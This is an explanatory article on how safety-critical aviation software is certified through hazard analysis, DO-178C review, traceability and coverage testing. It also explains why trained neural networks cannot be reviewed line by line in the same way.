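# Air-gapping, line-by-line review and certification of AI in safety-critical systems

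## Safety-critical systems, assurance levels and learned models

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a car's brakes, a hospital infusion pump and the shutdown equipment of a nuclear reactor. Most such systems now depend on software. The engineers who build them and the authorities who approve them want assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. For software, that evidence has traditionally come from people who check the code against written requirements and from outside bodies that check the record. Engineers also isolate critical systems from others that might interfere with them. This approach is harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody writes the part of a network that determines what it does.

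### Safety and security

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. They warn that people who work on AI often use "safety" for harms of every kind. Engineers of critical systems use the word in its narrow sense.

Safety and security overlap, since an intruder who takes over a brake controller can crash the car, but they call for different work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has aircraft makers consider gusts, lightning and bird strikes when they assess a system's safety. Its guidance on that assessment, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), leaves sabotage out of the definition of an external event, and separate industry standards deal with security. A company can do one job well and the other badly,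 so an autopilot that no intruder could reach may still fly the aircraft into a hill.

### From hazard to assurance level

Safety work starts with a hazard analysis, a search for ways a system could lead to harm. In aviation the first step is a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong, or acted when it wasn't wanted. Loss of the function is often the least serious of these, as Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A pilot will turn to the standby instrument if the altimeter goes blank, but may not if it shows a wrong but believable height. The engineers also consider the phase of flight, the weather, and whether the crew would notice the failure and could cope with it. Then they assign each failure condition to one of five severity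 classes.

The class determines how often the failure condition may occur. It also determines the assurance level, which sets how much evidence the developers must produce. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) bases the level on the worst credible failure condition, so software with one catastrophic failure mode and a dozen trivial ones gets the strictest level.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
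|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
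| D | Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), with no calculation required |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None |

Each limit is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Other industries use their own scales, and their letters don't correspond to aviation's. Car makers grade from A to D, with D the strictest, and industrial plants use 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

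The figure of one in a billion is older than most aircraft software. The FAA traces it to the British authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents were then happening about once in a million flight hours, and the British put roughly a tenth of them down to the design of aircraft systems, which gave a target for all such causes together of one in 10 million. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and shared the target out equally:

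10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

These are round numbers, and the figure of a hundred conditions was assumed for convenience. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, but it tells applicants that meeting it is not enough by itself if experience shows that the failure can happen. Where a society sets the limit is also a choice. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that people will tolerate deaths from autonomous vehicles 100 times less readily than deaths from accidents caused by human drivers.

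Hazard analysis has to be repeated as designers add safeguards. Fire in the cargo hold is a hazard, so designers add a system to detect and put out fires. They must then consider what happens if that system fails, or goes off when there is no fire. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute every failure of a modern aircraft to mistakes about what the system should have done and which hazards it faced, and none to code that departed from its specification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

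The functional hazard assessment is based on what a function does for the aircraft, regardless of how it is built, so it applies to a neural network in the same way as to a hand-written program. If a wrong runway position could kill everyone on board, the function that supplies the position is Level A in either case. The difficulty comes afterwards, in producing the evidence required for that level.

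### Why the rates belong to the whole function

The table's rate of less than once in a billion hours applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as "the display shows a wrong height and gives no warning", rather than to Level A software itself. Sensors, wiring, power supplies and computers can all contribute to that condition.

Failure-rate calculations work reasonably well for hardware, because parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. Redundancy lowers the rate. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A programming error, by contrast, is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so a second computer running the same program fails together with the first. The FAA's rules count multiple failures as one unless they can be shown to be independent.

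The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 guidance replaced, stated that its methods did not directly apply to software, because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained after development and testing. Exhaustive testing is possible only for simple systems, since a complex one has more states than anyone can list. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. For software, that means DO-178C, the standard by which civil aviation authorities accept airborne software.

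Rushby found a puzzle here. Under DO-178B, the version before the current one, developers had to meet 28 objectives at Level D, 57 at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. Nearly all of them concern correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness justify a lower rate of failure? The answer he favours, which he takes from Littlewood and others, is that the extra work makes it more probable that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so for any one use

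P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

If the chance of a dangerous flaw is 1 in 1,000, and flawed software would fail once in 10,000 uses, the chance of failure on any given use is 1 in 10 million. This reasoning explains, after the fact, a practice that already worked, and the first probability is an expert judgement because it can't be measured directly. But it shows that the purpose of reading and checking the software is to make a flaw improbable, which depends on having something to read.

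### Review, audit, certification and the air gap

People outside the field tend to confuse these four. In a review, a qualified person checks a requirement, a design or a piece of code against stated criteria to determine whether it is right. At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the developer must do some of this work. In an audit, someone independent of those who made the records, processes or products examines them against stated criteria to determine whether people did what they committed to do. Auditors typically ask whether the tests ran on the version now being delivered and whether anyone followed up the ones that failed. An audit can therefore find no problems even when the code is bad, if everyone followed a bad plan.

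Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product may go into service under the rules that apply to it. In civil aviation, the product is a complete aircraft, engine or propeller. The FAA does not certify software separately, because the hazards arise in the system around it, and a program that is harmless in one aircraft might be lethal in another. Rushby describes any certificate as resting on an argument that the evidence supports certain claims about safety. In aviation, that argument is mostly implicit in the standards. Some other industries ask the developer to write it out as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A written argument can be tailored to an unusual system, but it can also be poor. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found its safety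 case worthless.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted systems. A one-way link, which lets data pass in only one direction, is a looser arrangement. An air gap is a security measure that controls what can reach the system from outside over a network, and its effect does not depend on the quality of the software behind it.

Separation is also used to stop one fault from causing another. Physical separation means using different computers, with their own power and wiring, perhaps in different parts of the aircraft. Separation by software, or partitioning, lets several programs share one computer while the operating system and the processor keep each to its own memory and its own share of time. Partitioning saves weight and money, but the barrier itself can contain errors, so somebody has to assure it. The FAA takes this into account for passenger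 entertainment systems. Normal installation usually makes their isolation obvious enough for a simple inspection, but if the isolation relies on complex means, the maker may have to do a more formal evaluation or change the design. Physical separation needs checking too, since two computers in different bays may share a sensor or a power supply.

### Learned models

A learned model is a function whose numerical parameters, called weights, come from training on data. Most are neural networks. A network consists of many small units, each of which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed curve:

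output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. People write the code that does this arithmetic, and it is usually short. The network's response to a given input depends on its weights, which may number in the thousands or many billions.

Suppose a neural network has to estimate, from a camera image, how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. The developers collect images and record the true distance for each. They start with random weights, run an image through the network, and measure the error in its answer. A training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process is repeated over the whole collection many times. The developers then stop training and freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change once it is approved and installed. Running the frozen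 model on new images is called inference.

In conventional development, engineers break a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, then for the software, then for individual pieces of code. When a model learns to recognise runways from data, no one writes down what a runway looks like. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards, including DO-178, to this move from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

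The runway network is about the easiest case. It has one job and one kind of input. Its developers can state an operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work), such as certain approach angles in daylight with no snow on the ground. Because the network is frozen, the aircraft runs the same model that engineers tested.

If a model keeps learning in service, its weights drift away from the ones the authority examined, and two aircraft that were identical when they left the factory will slowly come to differ. EASA does not intend to allow this. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press account of the rules EASA proposed in November 2025, the agency says that learning must take place offline and that new versions must go through a controlled and documented change process. A retrained model is therefore a modified product, and the people responsible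 have to work out how much of the old evidence still holds. EASA would also initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The weights are usually frozen in use. But the output depends on everything in the conversation so far, and the surrounding software often picks among likely continuations at random, so freezing the weights constrains the model's behaviour much less than it does the runway network's. There is also no single function to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the assurance case. They argue that the difficulty with any learned component is specifying how it works and verifying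 that it works that way. With a general-purpose model the earlier steps are hard as well, because its maker does not know where people will use it and so cannot identify the hazards. Whoever builds a particular application has to do that.

Each of the older practices still partly applies to a frozen network. An auditor can trace where the training images came from, and an air gap keeps intruders away from the weights. A reviewer can read the code that does the arithmetic, but the weights are just a long list of numbers. The certification authority still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly, and it is unclear how much any of these practices can establish about a component whose behavior was learned from data.

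## How conventional safety-critical software is reviewed line by line

A reviewer can't judge a line of code without knowing what it is for. Developers who follow DO-178C therefore describe the same software several times, in increasing detail, and check each description against the one before it. The aircraft's engineers assign some of the system's requirements to software. The software team turns these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions the processor runs.

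DO-178C is organised around objectives, which are results developers must demonstrate, such as "the source code complies with the low-level requirements". EASA, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, treats the standard as one acceptable way to meet the rules and expects anyone who uses it to satisfy every objective for the software's level. Developers can largely choose how to do this. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, and found that the activities the standard describes are only suggestions. One company may hold review meetings, while another gives each document to a single engineer who signs for it.

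### One requirement, from system to object code

Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, developed software that lets a drone avoid other aircraft without a pilot's help, aiming for DO-178C Level B. They took the drone's functions from a NASA project: detect traffic, track it, judge the risk of collision, rank the threats, then choose and command a manoeuvre. They wrote the software's high-level requirements from the system requirements.

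The reviewer compares each high-level requirement with the system requirement it comes from. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides this into checking that the high-level requirements correctly include everything in the system requirements and that they contain nothing the system doesn't need. The reviewer also checks that the requirements are accurate, consistent and, from Level C upwards, verifiable. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C doesn't define "accurate", so each project has to agree on a definition.

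Zrelli and colleagues found gaps in two of the drone's requirements by modelling them in Alloy, a formal language with an analysis program that searches for situations in which a stated rule fails. The program found a case where the software had identified a threat but no manoeuvre followed. One requirement left open when a manoeuvre should start, and the other left open which threat came first if there were several. A programmer would have had to guess, and a code reviewer would have had no grounds for calling the guess wrong. The team rewrote both requirements so that every detected threat triggers a manoeuvre unless a more urgent one overrides it. Someone who had not drafted the requirements then checked all 16 against a checklist. The checklist records problems of accuracy or consistency and at least one requirement that nobody could have verified, all of which the team corrected.

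An invented low-level requirement can illustrate the remaining steps. Suppose it tells the software to command a manoeuvre if the other aircraft's track is valid and that aircraft is either too close already or will be within 30 seconds. The reviewer checks this against the high-level requirement and asks whether the method is sound. Can this drone get out of the way in 30 seconds? The programmer then writes:

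`if track_valid and (too_close or converging) then command_manoeuvre;`

The code reviewer compares the line with the low-level requirement to check that all three conditions are there and the brackets are in the right place. The reviewer also follows `too_close` back to the code that calculates it, to check that nobody has mixed up feet and metres, and checks that the code follows the project's coding rules.

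Object code is long and hard to follow, so people seldom review it line by line. Testers run it instead. They write tests from the requirements, work out the correct results beforehand, and compare them with what the program does. Some tests use ordinary inputs, and others use abnormal ones, such as a track that vanishes halfway through a manoeuvre. Testers must also show that the program works on the aircraft's computer, because a program that runs correctly on a desktop may run out of time or memory there.

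### How the objectives grow with the assurance level

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables of objectives in the standard. Five concern verification, covering requirements, design, code, testing, and the adequacy of the verification itself. The others cover planning, development, configuration management (keeping track of versions), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, publishes these totals:

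| Level | Objectives | Objectives met with independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 5 | None |
| C | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| B | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| A | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item is not the person who produced it. Published tables give the same number of objectives but differ on how many must be met with independence, and some give three fewer at every level. In all of them, that number rises by 13 from Level C to Level B, which matches the 13 independence requirements that Holloway and Graydon list.

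The largest step is from Level D to Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements and source code begin. At Level D, developers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but the standard doesn't require anyone to read the code. At Level C, somebody must check the source code, but it can be the programmer who wrote it. At Level B, independent checks become compulsory for both the high-level and low-level requirements, and for whether the code complies with the low-level requirements.

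Level B adds seven objectives to Level C's. Three concern compatibility with the target computer, three concern whether people can verify the design and code, and one is decision coverage. Level A, which covers software whose failure may destroy the aircraft, adds only two more, a stricter measure of test coverage and a check on object code that the compiler added. Most of the extra effort at Level A comes from the stricter coverage and from having other people repeat or check the developers' work.

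Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons why meeting these particular objectives should be enough, and in many places found none in either DO-178C or its supporting document. When they reconstructed the standard's reasoning, for much of it they could only write that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient for the level. The list came from long experience and may still be right, but without stated reasons it is hard to tell which objectives could be dropped or replaced when the technology changes.

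### Traceability and code that nobody asked for

Traceability means recording links from each requirement to the design and code that fulfil it and the tests that check it, and back again. If the developers forgot to implement or test a requirement, such as the one to rank threats, its link to code or tests will be missing.

Tracing code back to the requirements exposes additions that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer on the drone project adds a shortcut that turns off avoidance manoeuvres during ground tests, and forgets to remove it. The code may be tidy and work exactly as the programmer intended, but a reviewer looking for the requirement it fulfils won't find one. The team must then either remove the shortcut, or write a requirement for it and consider what would happen if it came on in flight.

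Some additions are legitimate, because designers often have to decide things that the system requirements leave open, such as how long to keep a track after the sensor loses sight of an aircraft. Under DO-178C, these decisions become derived requirements, which the software team must pass to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A safety engineer may know that a five-second limit, which looked harmless to the software engineer, could make the drone dodge an aircraft that has already gone.

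A careless engineer can link an unwanted piece of code to a vaguely worded requirement, and the matrix will still look complete. Different code can also meet the same requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a requirement to double a number `y`, which one programmer might write as `2 * y`, another as `y + y` and a third as `y / 0.5`. A tester who works from the requirement can't know which of these the program contains, or what special cases came with it. Developers therefore also measure which parts of the code their tests have run.

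### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised. Testers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code the tests missed. Code may be missed because a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. If testers wrote tests from the code instead, they could reach full coverage without noticing that a required function was absent.

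Statement coverage means that the tests have run every statement at least once. For the drone's line of code, one test in which the track is valid and the other aircraft is too close is enough, because the program then reaches the command. The program would pass that test even if the programmer had written `or` where the requirement called for `and`. Hayhurst and colleagues describe statement coverage as a minimum at best. They cite Glenford Myers, who wrote a standard book on testing, for the view that it is "generally considered useless".

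Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. A tester could achieve that for the drone by repeating the test with an invalid track. But in both tests the other aircraft is too close and not converging, so they would give the same results even if the programmer had left out everything in the brackets and written `if track_valid`.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies at Level A, deals with this weakness. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. If A stands for a valid track, B for too close and C for converging, the decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

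| Test | A: track valid | B: too close | C: converging | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate A, because only A changes between them and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995, over 16,000 had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For a decision with 36 conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

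Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss mistakes. If the programmer had put the brackets in the wrong place and written "(A and B) or C", all four tests in the table would give the same results. The two versions differ only when the track is invalid and the other aircraft seems to be converging. In that case, the faulty version would make the drone swerve to avoid something that may not exist. A tester who starts from the requirement has good reason to add that case.

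Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues consider software that should act above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 3,000. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 show that the software starts acting at the right altitude.

Modified condition/decision coverage also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. "(A and B) or (A and C)" is logically the same as "A and (B or C)", but DO-178B's definition counts the two appearances of A as separate conditions. Changing one always changes the other, so the analyst can't use the usual method of finding pairs of tests and has to work through the logic instead. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report from an industry survey that many developers considered the requirement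 difficult and its cost exorbitant. Still, it ties testing closely to the decisions that programmers wrote. For the same reason, it transfers poorly to a neural network, whose code contains very few decisions.

### What people find by reading

The best-known method for reading code in a group comes from Michael Fagan, who developed it at IBM in the 1970s. The participants study the code before they meet. At the meeting, one of them explains it piece by piece in their own words while the others look for errors. A moderator keeps them on task and records the errors they find, which the author corrects afterwards.

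*Reverse Engineering Software and Digital Systems*, a study by George Romanski and Mike DeWalt, provides evidence from aviation. The FAA commissioned it because some companies were writing requirements for existing code, and it feared that they would simply describe what the code did instead of working out what it should do. The data came from Romanski's own company, Verocel, and covered 13 projects with 250,000 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments. Engineers had found 77% of the recorded problems by using their judgement: 54% while studying material by hand to reconstruct missing documents, 15% in reviews, and 8% by noticing them during other work. Testing and coverage analysis accounted for the rest.

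These figures support the view that careful reading finds many problems, including some that testers would have found later or never. They don't show what share of all errors readers catch, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. The problems included faulty comments and documents as well as faulty code, and reconstruction was the main job on these projects, so it unsurprisingly produced the most findings. Reconstruction may also find more because an engineer who has to work out what code is for can't skim it, whereas a reviewer with a checklist can.

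### Eight steps and the accident record

Code review is a small part of the work of making an aircraft safe. The eight steps into which Bloomfield and Rushby divide that work, with an autopilot as the main example, are these:

1. Describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people involved.
2. Write the system requirements, such as holding altitude within a given range.
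3. Analyse the hazards, for instance the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements, which means establishing that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
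8. Write the assurance case.

Reviewing code against requirements is part of step 7. The mistakes that Bloomfield and Rushby blame for aircraft accidents occur in step 5, and sometimes in steps 1 to 4 as well. They point out that step 7 has its clean record even though its methods are elementary, mostly code review, testing, and static analysis (in which a program examines code without running it). These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them.

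Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though some came from faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make the same claim about crashes of commercial aircraft with software certified under DO-178.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, illustrate the distinction. MCAS, the software function that pushed the nose down, relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor gave a false high reading, the software responded as it should have to a true one. A reviewer comparing the code with its requirements could have found that they matched, and testers could have exercised every decision in the code without finding a fault. The requirements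 failed to cover a wrong sensor reading, which is a failure at step 5, and more reading at step 7 would not reliably have made up for it.

This record depends partly on how investigators assign blame. If a program does what its requirements state and the aircraft crashes, they will blame the requirements, even if the software's behavior caused the crash. DO-178C likewise does not cover errors in the system requirements. Even so, the record suggests that engineers are very good at making software do what it should when that is precisely specified. It is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to reading the code, because the same aircraft also have redundant systems and trained pilots, and there is no comparison fleet with unreviewed software. Rushby adds that the record becomes less relevant as aircraft include new kinds of system.

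### Compilers and installed programs

Reviewers also can't tell from source code what the compiler will do with it. An error in the compiler may turn a correct line into wrong instructions. More often, the compiler adds instructions of its own, for example to check that the program doesn't read past the end of a table. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, that tests which run every statement of the source code might run 75% or less of the resulting object code.

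Engineers therefore don't trust a compiler's output unless they have qualified the compiler, which means showing that they can rely on it. Testers run the object code, and at Level A someone must also verify any object code that does not trace to the source code. An error that appears only with unusual inputs can still get through if no test uses them. A newer version of the same compiler may produce slightly different instructions from the same source code, so developers have to record which version they used.

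Code review helps only if the reviewed program is the one on board the aircraft. Someone may load last month's version, or build the program from files that nobody reviewed, and even a thorough, fully documented review would not reveal this. DO-178C addresses the problem through configuration management, which applies from Level D upwards. Developers label every version of every item, record every change and keep an archive from which they can rebuild an old version exactly. Controls on loading are meant to ensure that only authorised versions go into aircraft and that people know which version each aircraft has. Holloway and Graydon conclude that the standard's whole argument relies critically on the integrity of these records.

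## Why a trained network cannot be reviewed line by line

All of this checking requires someone who can explain what each line is for. People can check a neural network in much the same way if it is small enough.

### A network small enough to read

Suppose a collision-avoidance system needs the vertical distance between two aircraft whose heights, in thousands of feet, are x and y. A network can calculate it with two rectified units. A rectified unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network's output is the sum of the two units:

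distance = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

| | Weight on x | Weight on y | Constant | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A reviewer can check all eight numbers. If the first aircraft is higher, unit 1 outputs the difference and unit 2 outputs zero. If the second is higher, the outputs are reversed, and if they are level, both units output zero. These cases cover every pair of heights, so the reviewer knows the network is right without running it. The reviewer can also trace each unit to a requirement. Unit 1 handles the case where the first aircraft is higher, and if someone had added a third unit, the reviewer would ask which requirement called for it.

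Engineers can build other functions by hand in the same way. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) gives exact formulas for the larger of two numbers, the smaller of two numbers, and the absolute value, |z| = 2 max(0, z) − z. Setting z = x − y in the last formula gives the distance between the aircraft with one rectified unit instead of two. The original network would also work just as well if a unit's input weights were five times larger and its output weight five times smaller. Quite different lists of numbers can therefore produce identical behaviour, though an engineer who picks one of them can explain the choice.

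### What training does to the weights

A training program only reduces the error, so it provides no such explanation. If it trained the two-unit network, it might stop at input weights of 2.31 and −2.31 and an output weight of 0.433, which a patient reviewer could still recognise as subtraction. With fifty units, dozens might each compute part of the answer, and none would correspond to "the first aircraft is higher".

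One unit can also serve several purposes. Suppose the network must compute the distance for three pairs of aircraft. Six units would allow two for each pair. If the network has only four, training may find weights that make the pairs share units, which works tolerably well as long as the pairs are seldom active together. Researchers call this superposition. An article in the online Transformer Circuits Thread describes small models that stored more features than they had room for, with some interference, when few features were present at a time. Some of these models also computed absolute values, the distance function above, in shared units. A reviewer can't approve or reject a weight in such a network on its own, because a value that looks slightly wrong for one pair may be a compromise that lets another pair use the same unit.

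Real networks are also much larger. Researchers have built experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 units in between. Each is very small for a neural network but has about 13,000 weights. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, the units that researchers usually study.

### Weights and requirements

The first difficulty, which arises before training, is that nobody has a complete specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, so developers supply examples instead. Redman, Ward and Carrico discuss this problem in *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), written for a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. They conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs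 the system will receive.

Trained weights don't trace to requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, assume that it is practically impossible to link individual weights to particular functions of the network, and conclude that developers can't achieve DO-178C's traceability objectives for it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, goes a little further and considers these objectives irrelevant to a network, because its layers, neurons and weights, and the lines of code that run it, don't represent design choices that could be traced to a requirement.

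Dmitriev and colleagues consider two ways of fitting a network into the existing standard, DO-178C. One is to treat the network's weights as settings, which the standard allows developers to keep in a separate data file, such as a configuration table. But developers must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

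Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. A network is a list of arithmetic operations, so it is detailed enough to write code from, and a reviewer can check that the code carries out exactly those operations. But someone must also verify the low-level requirements, and people can't judge by reading whether a few million weights are accurate and consistent. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to Level D, where the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements. They find that developers can meet every Level D objective this way.

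This is a legitimate use of the standard, but nobody reviews the network's contents, which would be required from Level C upwards. Dmitriev and colleagues also find that planning, configuration management and quality assurance work for a network at any level, because these processes hardly depend on the technology.

### One test covers all the code

The code that runs a network is usually short. For rectified units it looks roughly like this:

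```
for each layer
    for each unit in the layer
        total := constant
        for each input to the unit
            total := total + weight * input
        if total < 0 then output := 0 else output := total
```

These lines will run the two-unit network or one with a billion units. A conventional program for the vertical distance looks different:

`if x > y then distance := x - y else distance := y - x;`

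A test with heights of 7 and 4 exercises only the first half of this line. Coverage analysis shows that no test has reached the second half, so the tester adds one in which the second aircraft is higher. When the tester runs the first test on the network, the loop visits both units. Unit 1's total is 3 and unit 2's is −3, so the `if` condition is true for one unit and false for the other. Because the `if` has only one condition, this single test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and even the modified condition/decision coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A.

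Suppose that unit 2's weight on y is 0 when it should be 1. In the same test, its total is −7, so the unit outputs zero as before and the network gives the correct answer of 3. Coverage is still complete. But with heights of 4 and 7, the faulty network gives 0, so it treats two aircraft 3,000 feet apart as being at the same height. In the conventional program, a mistake affecting that case would have been in code that the coverage analysis had flagged as untested.

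Large networks behave in the same way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), almost any input image is enough for an image network. Developers measure structural coverage partly to help show that a program has no unintended functions, according to official guidance quoted in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). But developers of a network can meet the coverage objective without learning anything about its unintended functions.

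### When the data leave something out

Reviewers of conventional software sometimes find a missing requirement by thinking of a case that the text doesn't deal with. A missing case is harder to notice in a collection of pictures. Someone who looks through 100,000 images of runways may not realise that none of them shows a runway with roadworks beside it. The omission doesn't show up in the network either, which calculates a distance from the centreline whatever image it is given. Cofer warns in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that inputs unlike those in training can produce novel patterns of activity in a network, and therefore unexpected and possibly dangerous outputs. Structural coverage can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient data, as Cofer points out in his 2023 talk.

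A network can also learn things from its data that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image network that had learned to tell woks from frying pans by their shapes and by the food around them. Noodles counted in favour of a wok, and when researchers added noodles to the corner of a picture, they fooled the network 45% of the time. In a conventional program, traceability would have exposed a rule about noodles. The network had no line of code for this rule, so its developers could find it only by studying the network's behaviour, the photographs or the activity of its neurons.

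### A frozen network is not random

A frozen network, such as the one that locates the runway, normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, because inference is fixed arithmetic. The two-unit network will give 3 for heights of 7 and 4 however many times anyone runs it, and a network with a million units is just as repeatable. People often say instead that aviation's methods don't fit because AI systems are non-deterministic, which means that the same input can produce different outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) gives this reason. It applies to many chatbots, whose software picks words partly at random.

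There are small exceptions because computers round their results, so a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order may get a slightly different total. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on limited avionics hardware, which can introduce subtle discrepancies. Engineers know how to control these differences. A chatbot's maker can likewise switch off the random choice, but that would hardly make the chatbot easier to certify.

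Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "statistical rather than deterministic", which Zietsman quotes from a report by CoDANN, an EASA project on neural networks. The phrase describes the link between requirements and implementation. Developers produce a set of weights by giving the training program examples, then measure how often the result is right. A network developed this way can still give exactly the same output every time it receives the same input.

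The main difficulty is predicting what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried. Redman and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to an image too slight for a person to see led a network to give worse or wrong answers. They add that this undermines human review, since the reviewer and the network may respond to different things in the same picture. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of learned models "neither random nor unpredictable", because a model responds consistently to similar inputs. They are right that the outputs are not random, but they seem to overstate how predictable they are.

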